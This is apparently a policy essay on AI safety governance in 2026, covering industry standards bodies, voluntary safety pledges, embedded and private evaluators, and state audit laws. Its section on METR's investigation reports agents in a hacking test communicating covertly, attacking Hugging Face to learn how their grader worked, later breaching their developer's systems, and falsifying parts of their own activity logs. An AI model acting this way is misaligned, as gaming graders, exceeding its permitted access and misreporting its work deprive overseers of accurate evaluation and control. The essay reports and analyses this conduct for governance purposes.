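Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies deciding who writes them and whose interests they protect. 李 reports that some in the industry also worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

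The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies could afford heavy compliance costs that would crush new ones. It also questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei favours, noting that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But he observes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

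A company can benefit from a rule and still be right about it, so these motives don't show whether the tests are worthwhile, but they make it more important to examine how the rules would affect competitors. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses the cost objection, because most start-ups would pay nothing. It doesn't help a company like Cohere that hopes to reach the frontier. Such a company would face the full procedure just as it began to challenge the leaders, under standards it had no part in writing.

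Open models are the hardest case. A standard might reasonably require developers to be able to withdraw a model if a serious flaw appears, but no developer that publishes weights could meet that requirement, however carefully it tested the model. The founders could defend the rule on safety grounds but would also gain customers from it, so an outsider would struggle to tell which reason had mattered more.

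*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) recommends independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Independence from the president is an advantage, because an administration could otherwise favour companies it liked or block a rival's release for political reasons. But a body free of White House control can still depend on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for money, technical staff and the models it tests.

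Some safeguards wouldn't need a new law. The authority could give people from outside the founding companies a majority on its board, open its meetings on standards to any developer, and charge small companies less for the same certificate. It could also publish the reasons for each threshold and let rejected applicants appeal to someone the members didn't appoint. Hassabis's plan to put open-source representatives on the board would be a start. A larger, more varied board would take longer to agree, so the founders would lose some of the speed that made a group of three attractive.

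## Voluntary pledges as the signatories multiplied, from 2023 to the White House Accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could limit their planned standards body to three members because they were setting it up themselves. Since 2023, governments have mostly sought broader participation by asking developers to sign public safety pledges and then inviting more to join. A pledge is easy to extend because each signatory decides how to carry it out, so a newcomer doesn't need access to anyone's models or a share of an evaluator's time.

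The table compares five pledges. Its third column shows how many of the eleven developers listed earlier (five American and six Chinese) took part at the start or, for the first pledge, by 2024.

| Pledge | Companies | Of the eleven | Promise about evaluation | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | 4 | Internal and external red-teaming of major new models | No penalty, no monitoring |
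| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | 6 | A published framework with risk thresholds, and no model above them | No penalty, but anyone can see if a framework is missing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | 5 | An outside check on each company's own controls | No penalty, possible action by the FTC |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 | 2 | Some independent testing | No announced sanctions |
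| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | 4 at the launch | 3 | No reported testing duty | None reported |

A long list of signatories can include few frontier developers. Ten companies signed the Paris call, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are among the eleven frontier developers, while the Accord's six signatories include all five American developers in that group. A pledge with more signatories can also be more precise. The 16 companies at Seoul made a more exact promise about dangerous models than the six that signed the Accord. They could agree on it because each would write its own version of the rule.

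### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledge was fairly detailed about evaluation for a three-page document. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within the pledge's scope, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and societal harms such as bias. But they didn't promise any set amount of testing, and they could release a model regardless of what the testers found.

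When the second group signed, the White House changed which models the pledge covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, which a company behind the frontier might never build. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so weaker developers also had commitments to meet as the group became more varied.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 whether they would continue. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A promise to one administration probably loses some force when the next has little interest in it, though declining to comment isn't a breach.

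### How well the companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

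A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which isn't the same as finding a breach. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that kept its good practices private would score badly.

The average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. The averages for the eight commitments were far apart:

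| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest score, for watermarking, overstates what the companies did, because half of them got credit despite making no audio or visual models. Red-teaming, the commitment closest to safety evaluation, scored much lower. Seven companies could show that they tested their models internally, and eight could show that they used outside testers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered every risk on the White House's list. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed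 to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

The paper is inconsistent about its lowest average score, which is for the security of model weights. The abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, and the introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. But the detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Both averages are very low, although some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

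### Why the first signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both figures match the paper's detailed table, but its text gives lower marks to Palantir and Scale AI. Using those marks would reduce the September average to about 43 per cent and widen the gap only slightly.

The study can't show that commitments weaken as a group grows. By the time Wang and colleagues collected their evidence, all 15 companies belonged to the same group, along with Apple. Nobody scored the first seven while they were the only signatories, so the study has no small group to compare with a large one.

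The first cohort consisted of Inflection and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The six members averaged 74.4 per cent, while Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, which is below the average of the companies that joined later. One company is weak evidence, but this suggests that the type of company mattered more than being among the first to sign.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first cohort did better because the commitments suited its businesses more closely. They think extra time to publish evidence is a less likely explanation, because both cohorts had more than 15 months. A promise to protect model weights, for instance, means little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Large developers can also afford more staff to test models and report on the tests. The Forum's influence is also hard to isolate, because it admits only companies that can already show safety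 practices.

To measure the effect of group size, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after others joined, or compare similar companies in groups of different sizes.

### What happened after Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The list was much more international than the White House's and included Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France.

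Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. According to the British government's announcement in FE News, *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. They were to publish the thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

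This improved on the 2023 commitments because a bad evaluation result was supposed to stop a model, and because outsiders could easily check whether a company had published its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. By then, four more companies had joined the newer commitments, bringing the number of signatories to 20.

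Ten of the twelve were original signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and the start-up Magic. About ten months after the deadline, six of the original 16 still had no policy on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Mistral and Zhipu.ai had trained models above the EU's computing threshold by mid-2025, so the companies missing from the list weren't all far from the frontier.

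Publishing a framework was also the easier part of the promise. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain both. METR also found that all twelve provide for later updates, so a company can loosen a threshold by revising its policy. Anthropic later dropped a safety guarantee for new models, as Thomas noted in his criticism of the Forum. Because each company can rewrite its commitment alone, rivals get little assurance from it, even if they all follow their commitments to the letter.

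### The White House Accord's four layers

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. He called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Amodei was more cautious and said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

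The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It has four layers:

1. The company uses internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
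2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer is mostly verification in Brundage and colleagues' sense. The auditor checks whether a company's controls do what the company intended, and doesn't have to run its own tests for dangerous capabilities. A company with modest controls that worked as designed could therefore get a good report.

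Each company does most of this work alone. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The main thing the signatories promise to do together is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That probably helps explain why Meta signed, and it might well have rejected a text that required common tests. The Accord opens with Meta's own principle that every company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, and Zuckerberg called the agreement "a significant positive step".

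According to the National Law Review, the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no duty to publish their findings, and it lets each company choose its own auditor. The Accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem, so a committee could ask management to look into an alarming report and still let the release go ahead.

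In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects to the wording. The former official points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that nobody could prove such a statement false. This is a fair criticism of the main clause but not of the whole text, because the signatories also declare near the end that each company is "committed to doing this". The larger problem is that they committed to "robust" controls without agreeing on what counts as robust.

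### Deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The Accord had no dates until the six companies met administration officials on 3 December 2026. The White House then announced several milestones, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

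None of these deadlines had arrived by 4 December, but they make the Accord easier to check because they set dates for specific steps, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The milestones also do not specify whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. The auditors' reports would be comparable only if the standards were shared.

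The officials at the meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created to oversee AI policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the Accord's last milestone, so the task force could use the first evidence of compliance if the companies provide it.

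Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks.

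The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but didn't say how they would respond to either. Participants didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. The task force is near the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, where officials rely on persuasion and warnings. It could still be useful there, because the government would learn from incident reports about failures that rivals and customers can't see. The strongest sanctions it could draw on belong to its members' own agencies, such as the FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's four leaders.

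### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris call for AI safety and security was one of two further pledges from outside the United States. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November 2026. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, names ten companies that signed with them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed.

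According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes seriously wrong. The signatories also want a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's account, adds that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

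On paper, the framework in the French announcement is closer to shared safety evaluation than the Accord is. A directory would let customers and rival developers compare results, whereas the Accord's auditors can report entirely in private. But the announcement had no timetable or sanctions, and "some" testing could mean very little. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. Without them, the framework would be shared mainly by OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies, several of which don't build frontier models.

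The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer still. The Ditchley Foundation published them on 4 December 2026, after King Charles III brought technology leaders together at a Scottish country house that autumn. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch. Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans should always remain in control, terms that almost any developer could endorse without changing any of its tests.

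Such statements may have some diplomatic value. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and companies that have publicly accepted a principle may find it awkward to oppose a treaty that repeats it. But the principles are too general for anyone to break, so they do little to govern evaluation.

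### Could anyone enforce a public promise?

The law requires CFIUS's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official suggests judging the Accord by the same standard. The December milestones partly meet the verification requirement, at least for simple steps such as hiring an auditor. Enforcement is harder because the Accord names no agency and has no penalties.

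The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC could fill that gap. US law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, so a company that publicly promised an independent audit and then didn't arrange one might face an FTC case. The agency would generally have to show that the company had made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was important to their decisions.

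The FTC would struggle to bring a case over the Accord's original text, because it would have to prove that controls weren't "robust" when nobody had defined the word. A case over the milestones is more promising, because a false statement that an auditor had started work would be a straightforward misrepresentation. The case would be stronger if each company announced its auditor itself, since so far the White House has described the promises on the companies' behalf. A bank that chose a model partly because of such an announcement would be a plausible victim.

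The FTC also has a better chance of detecting a breach than most outsiders, because it can compel companies to hand over evidence. It was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contained their agents and disclosed incidents. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the agency planned to demand documents and executives' testimony. Its power to punish a breach is weaker. In a first deception case, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and fines generally follow only if the company breaks the order. A developer racing to release a model might accept that risk.

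Punishing broken promises also encourages companies to promise less. A developer that had signed nothing, or had published the vaguest possible framework, would have the least to fear. Cato acknowledges that the Accord has no clear consequence for a new developer that ignores it. Courts might come to treat the four layers as the standard of care for the whole industry, including companies that never signed, but that could take years.

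Cato also worries that the government might have too much freedom. Nobody has specified which sanctions officials may use, who decides whether controls are adequate, or whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit. That leaves room for political favouritism. Ferguson would both help oversee the Accord and bring any case about it, and he was already suspicious of developers' motives. He may act fairly, but a statute that defined duties and penalties would give companies and courts a firmer basis for checking whether he had.

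### Faster than law, or nothing new?

The best argument for voluntary steps with deadlines is their speed. If the signatories meet the first deadline, all six will have an external auditor within 93 days of signing the Accord. Legislators would have struggled to define a frontier model, an auditor and a suitable penalty in that time, let alone pass a bill. Voluntary steps are also easier to revise. According to the National Law Review, a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may last longer than detailed rules about how to build a model.

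The Seoul commitments give this argument some support. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, well before California's SB 53 required large developers to write, publish and comply with one, so lawmakers could see what a framework looked like before they required it. But a deadline makes failure easier to notice without penalizing it. The Seoul commitments had a deadline too, and six of the original 16 companies still had no policy on METR's list long after it passed.

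AI Central is much less favourable to the Accord, arguing that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight, and that the text required less than these companies had publicly called for that same month. This is partly right, since all six had published a safety policy by December 2025, and METR found that each policy included some form of internal or external accountability.

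However, a company can have safeguards that don't work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, despite the controls those companies had in place. A competent auditor could therefore add a lot even if the Accord created no new safeguards. The signatories also may not have been doing everything in the Accord already. Wang and colleagues scored five of the six companies on whether they empowered their trust and safety teams, and found adequate evidence only for Google. Those teams' job differs somewhat from that of the Accord's internal team, and the evidence is from 2024, but it is a reason not to assume that the companies were already following the Accord's terms.

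AI Central also raises the charge of entrenchment that SAFA's founders faced. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did so, the six signatories would already comply. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), internal controls and outside auditors already appear in state and federal drafts, so the Accord didn't originate the idea. The four layers are too general to exclude many competitors by themselves. The burden on smaller companies would depend on the detailed standards, which the signatories have agreed to work out at their own meetings.

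## Private evaluators, hired by developers or approved by states

The White House Accord's six signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. If several of them hired the same one, they would share an evaluator without giving rivals access to their models. But an evaluator can do only what its contract with each developer allows. Several American states have also begun to pass laws on who may evaluate models and what legal effect their evaluations have.

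### One evaluator in place of many agreements

Developers that test one another directly need a contract for every pair, while a common evaluator needs one with each developer. Three developers need three contracts either way, but 11 developers would need 11 contracts with a common evaluator instead of 55.

The saving in contracts shrinks when each developer hires several evaluators, as OpenAI did in November with four. If all eleven developers did the same, they would need 44 contracts. With five evaluators each, they would need 55, as many as if every developer contracted directly with every other. The evaluators would still have the advantage of not competing with the developers, and Ball points out that using an intermediary also lowers the antitrust risk.

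An evaluator's findings depend on its access, including how much time it has. OpenAI agreed to give the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, according to NPR. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The AEF-1 standard for evaluations suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects the problem to get worse.

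Evaluators can also have financial and personal ties to developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses when working with their models. It has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of the METR staff and collaborators on one evaluation also had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. An evaluator that refused all such ties would probably struggle to find staff who understand the models.

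Developers can also decline to invite an evaluator back. California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" for this reason, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A shared evaluator should be somewhat bolder than one with a single client, because with eleven equal clients it would lose only 9 per cent of its work if one left. But the other ten would see how it had treated that client, and it could lose more than one contract if it gained a reputation for harsh reports.

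### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a well-documented example of what a private evaluator can do on a developer's terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

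METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. It charged no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

About 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking ability, in which some tasks were impossible, found a way to communicate when they should have had no contact with each other. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, not to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed their main motive. The Decoder's early account, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, instead describes OpenAI as having reported that the agents were after the solutions.

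METR also found that in about 7 per cent of the records it checked, agents had falsified small parts of their accounts of what they had done. An evaluator that relies on a developer's logs can therefore be misled even if the developer is honest.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR could not look into earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. It could explain much of what the agents had done but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings.

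The data also lacked a small part of the activity, and the records were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR mostly used an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack, and that in one case the AI analyst had played down another agent's deception. METR had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

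OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, so METR stated at the top that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but it disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

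METR's judgement was independent only within the questions and evidence that OpenAI gave it. Still, METR published embarrassing findings and described its own constraints in detail, so one LessWrong commenter's argument that nobody should call the report independent seems too strong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts METR and Redwood's analysis at 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report. The public learned a good deal that it might not have learned otherwise. The same commenter wanted investigators to have similar access to what America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

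METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but because participation is voluntary, each company still decides which of its incidents an evaluator can examine.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic permanently. Six days later the company named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk directly to staff.

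Embedding evaluators in companies would solve some of the problems METR faced, since they wouldn't need an invitation after an accident. They could also check how a company uses its models internally, which tests just before release can miss. But embedded evaluators could still fail to notice a problem. Fortune reports that OpenAI was unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, even though its employees had at least as much access as any embedded evaluator would.

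Accenture is not an obvious choice for an independent evaluator, because a report that scared customers away from Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales. It agreed in 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models and to have 30,000 of its people trained on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. It also sells a security product that runs on Claude.

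The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a public letter from more than 100 AI researchers, published on the day of the announcement. The researchers argued that no frontier developer should own or govern an embedded evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with developers, and that its pay should never depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. METR would come closer to meeting all three, and Anthropic said it was discussing a role for METR, which METR would fund itself. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

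By late September, Anthropic had a partner and a budget but was still working out many details. The company acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, an evaluator with access to almost everything might be able to publish very little of what it finds.

Altman said that OpenAI would offer similar access, and the four agreements OpenAI announced in November provide some of it. But Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will follow, among other things, why managers decide to release a model, and an evaluator can examine unfinished models and training data without learning that.

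The two companies' plans could eventually produce a shared evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. However, the industry was also discussing a ban on working at two labs at once, because of security concerns. If the ban applied to individuals, Accenture could still send different teams to different labs, but the teams would need rules on what they could tell each other. If it applied to whole organisations, eleven developers would need at least eleven evaluators and would lose most of the advantage of sharing.

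### What the states have enacted

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 regulates anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer such audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state's Government Operations Agency will approve for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

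Neither law requires a developer to hire an evaluator. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which allows IVOs to charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but forbids payment that depends on the result. The text also requires the agency to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals could use these groups to discuss standards with officials present, which might make their lawyers more comfortable than a private meeting would.

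Connecticut set up a pilot scheme in the spring of 2026. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Institute for Law and AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A developer certified by one of them will be in a stronger position if it is sued, but it won't be immune.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot |
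|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Auditors that apply to become IVOs | Up to five IVOs and the developers they certify |
| Who approves the auditor | Government Operations Agency, by registration | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Consumer-protection department |
| Who pays | Auditors pay an annual fee to register | The developer may pay the IVO | Typically the developer |
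| What a pass earns the developer | No set benefit | A court can take the audit into account | Help in court, but not full protection |
| What a failure costs the developer | No set penalty | No liability for that reason alone | No certificate to show a court |

Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers from 2028. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that the state's framework took inspiration from California's SB 53. A compulsory audit prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether. But it doesn't by itself settle who picks the auditor, and an audit that checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan will do little about a weak plan.

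The penalties in California fall mainly on auditors. An IVO can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor cybersecurity or failing to follow proper standards. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the state can remove a registered auditor for breaking the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. An early version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so auditors who hope to work for the developer later still have a reason to be lenient.

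The legal benefit to developers of choosing an audit also shrank. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rewritten bill on 9 September, so LawAI's description of SB 813 as having failed is true only of the liability shield.

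Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the effect of that phrase is unclear but an audit may help a developer in court. An audit could also hurt a developer that had ignored an auditor's warning about a flaw, since the plaintiff would want the report. A developer that expects a bad result may decide not to commission an audit, much as fear of creating a written record could keep companies out of Musk's cross-testing scheme.

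OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The concern is reasonable for developers that operate in many states, since each state could demand a slightly different audit. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to accept equivalent audits where practicable and to align its criteria with existing standards.

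On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the legal deadline, and to open the register of auditors the same year. Even so, the Accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors before California has approved any IVOs.

In November a panel of experts appointed by Newsom recommended going much further by requiring companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. These were still only proposals at the start of December, as California's legislators could not introduce bills until the 7th.

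### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

LawAI objects to these schemes because developers typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An IVO may lose a customer by failing a developer and gain several through a reputation for leniency. California's ban on result-dependent fees prevents the crudest abuse, but an auditor still has an incentive to be lenient if it hopes for repeat business. If it hopes for five annual contracts, it has four future fees at stake when it writes its first report.

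The credit-rating industry is an unwelcome precedent for private evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted.

Supporters of competing verifiers worry more that officials lack expertise and make rules too slowly. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to keep improving to win business. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this approach "regulatory markets". The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers have to pay one of them for oversight.

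These proposals address the conflict of interest by having the government oversee the verifiers. It can withdraw a verifier's licence for being too lenient with its clients, and under Ball's plan those clients would also lose their legal protection. This works only if the government discovers the leniency before an accident reveals it. But the government needs outside verifiers because it knows less than the developers, so it may not notice in time. California would do better if it occasionally had a second evaluator repeat an audit, since officials could then compare two expert opinions without testing the model themselves.

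LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage. An insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected claims. If the insurer relies on a lenient assessment of half a per cent and charges $5 million, it will lose an average of $5 million a year. An evaluator that makes the same mistake may lose nothing, even after an accident.

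Insurance is an improvement because it gives someone other than the developer a financial reason to want an accurate evaluation. It is weakest for the worst accidents, because insurers have little history from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and can't pay for damage greater than their own assets. They might also underprice policies to win customers. And they would still have to hire skilled evaluators from the same small pool as everyone else.

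A simpler change is to have developers help pay for evaluators without choosing them. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's panel wants the state to consider assigning evaluators to companies. Hadfield, one of the best-known supporters of private verifiers, was one of the panel's four members, so she is evidently willing to consider limiting developers' choice.

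If an official assigned evaluators, developers could no longer look for a cheaper or more competent one, and the official would have to match each model with people who understood it. If the official favoured certain firms, evaluators would have reason to please the state instead of the developer. With only a handful of developers, these problems seem manageable, and assignment seems better than the current arrangement.

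None of these proposals specifies how much access the evaluator gets. A state could assign METR to evaluate a company and pay METR's expenses, but if the law let the company choose the dates, questions and redactions, the evaluation might be much like the Hugging Face investigation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should therefore set out how extensive evaluations have to be.

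Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. That is a fair criticism of checklist audits, but a company can also commission a superficial test voluntarily, for publicity, and then nobody has the power to demand a better one.

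### Are there enough evaluators?

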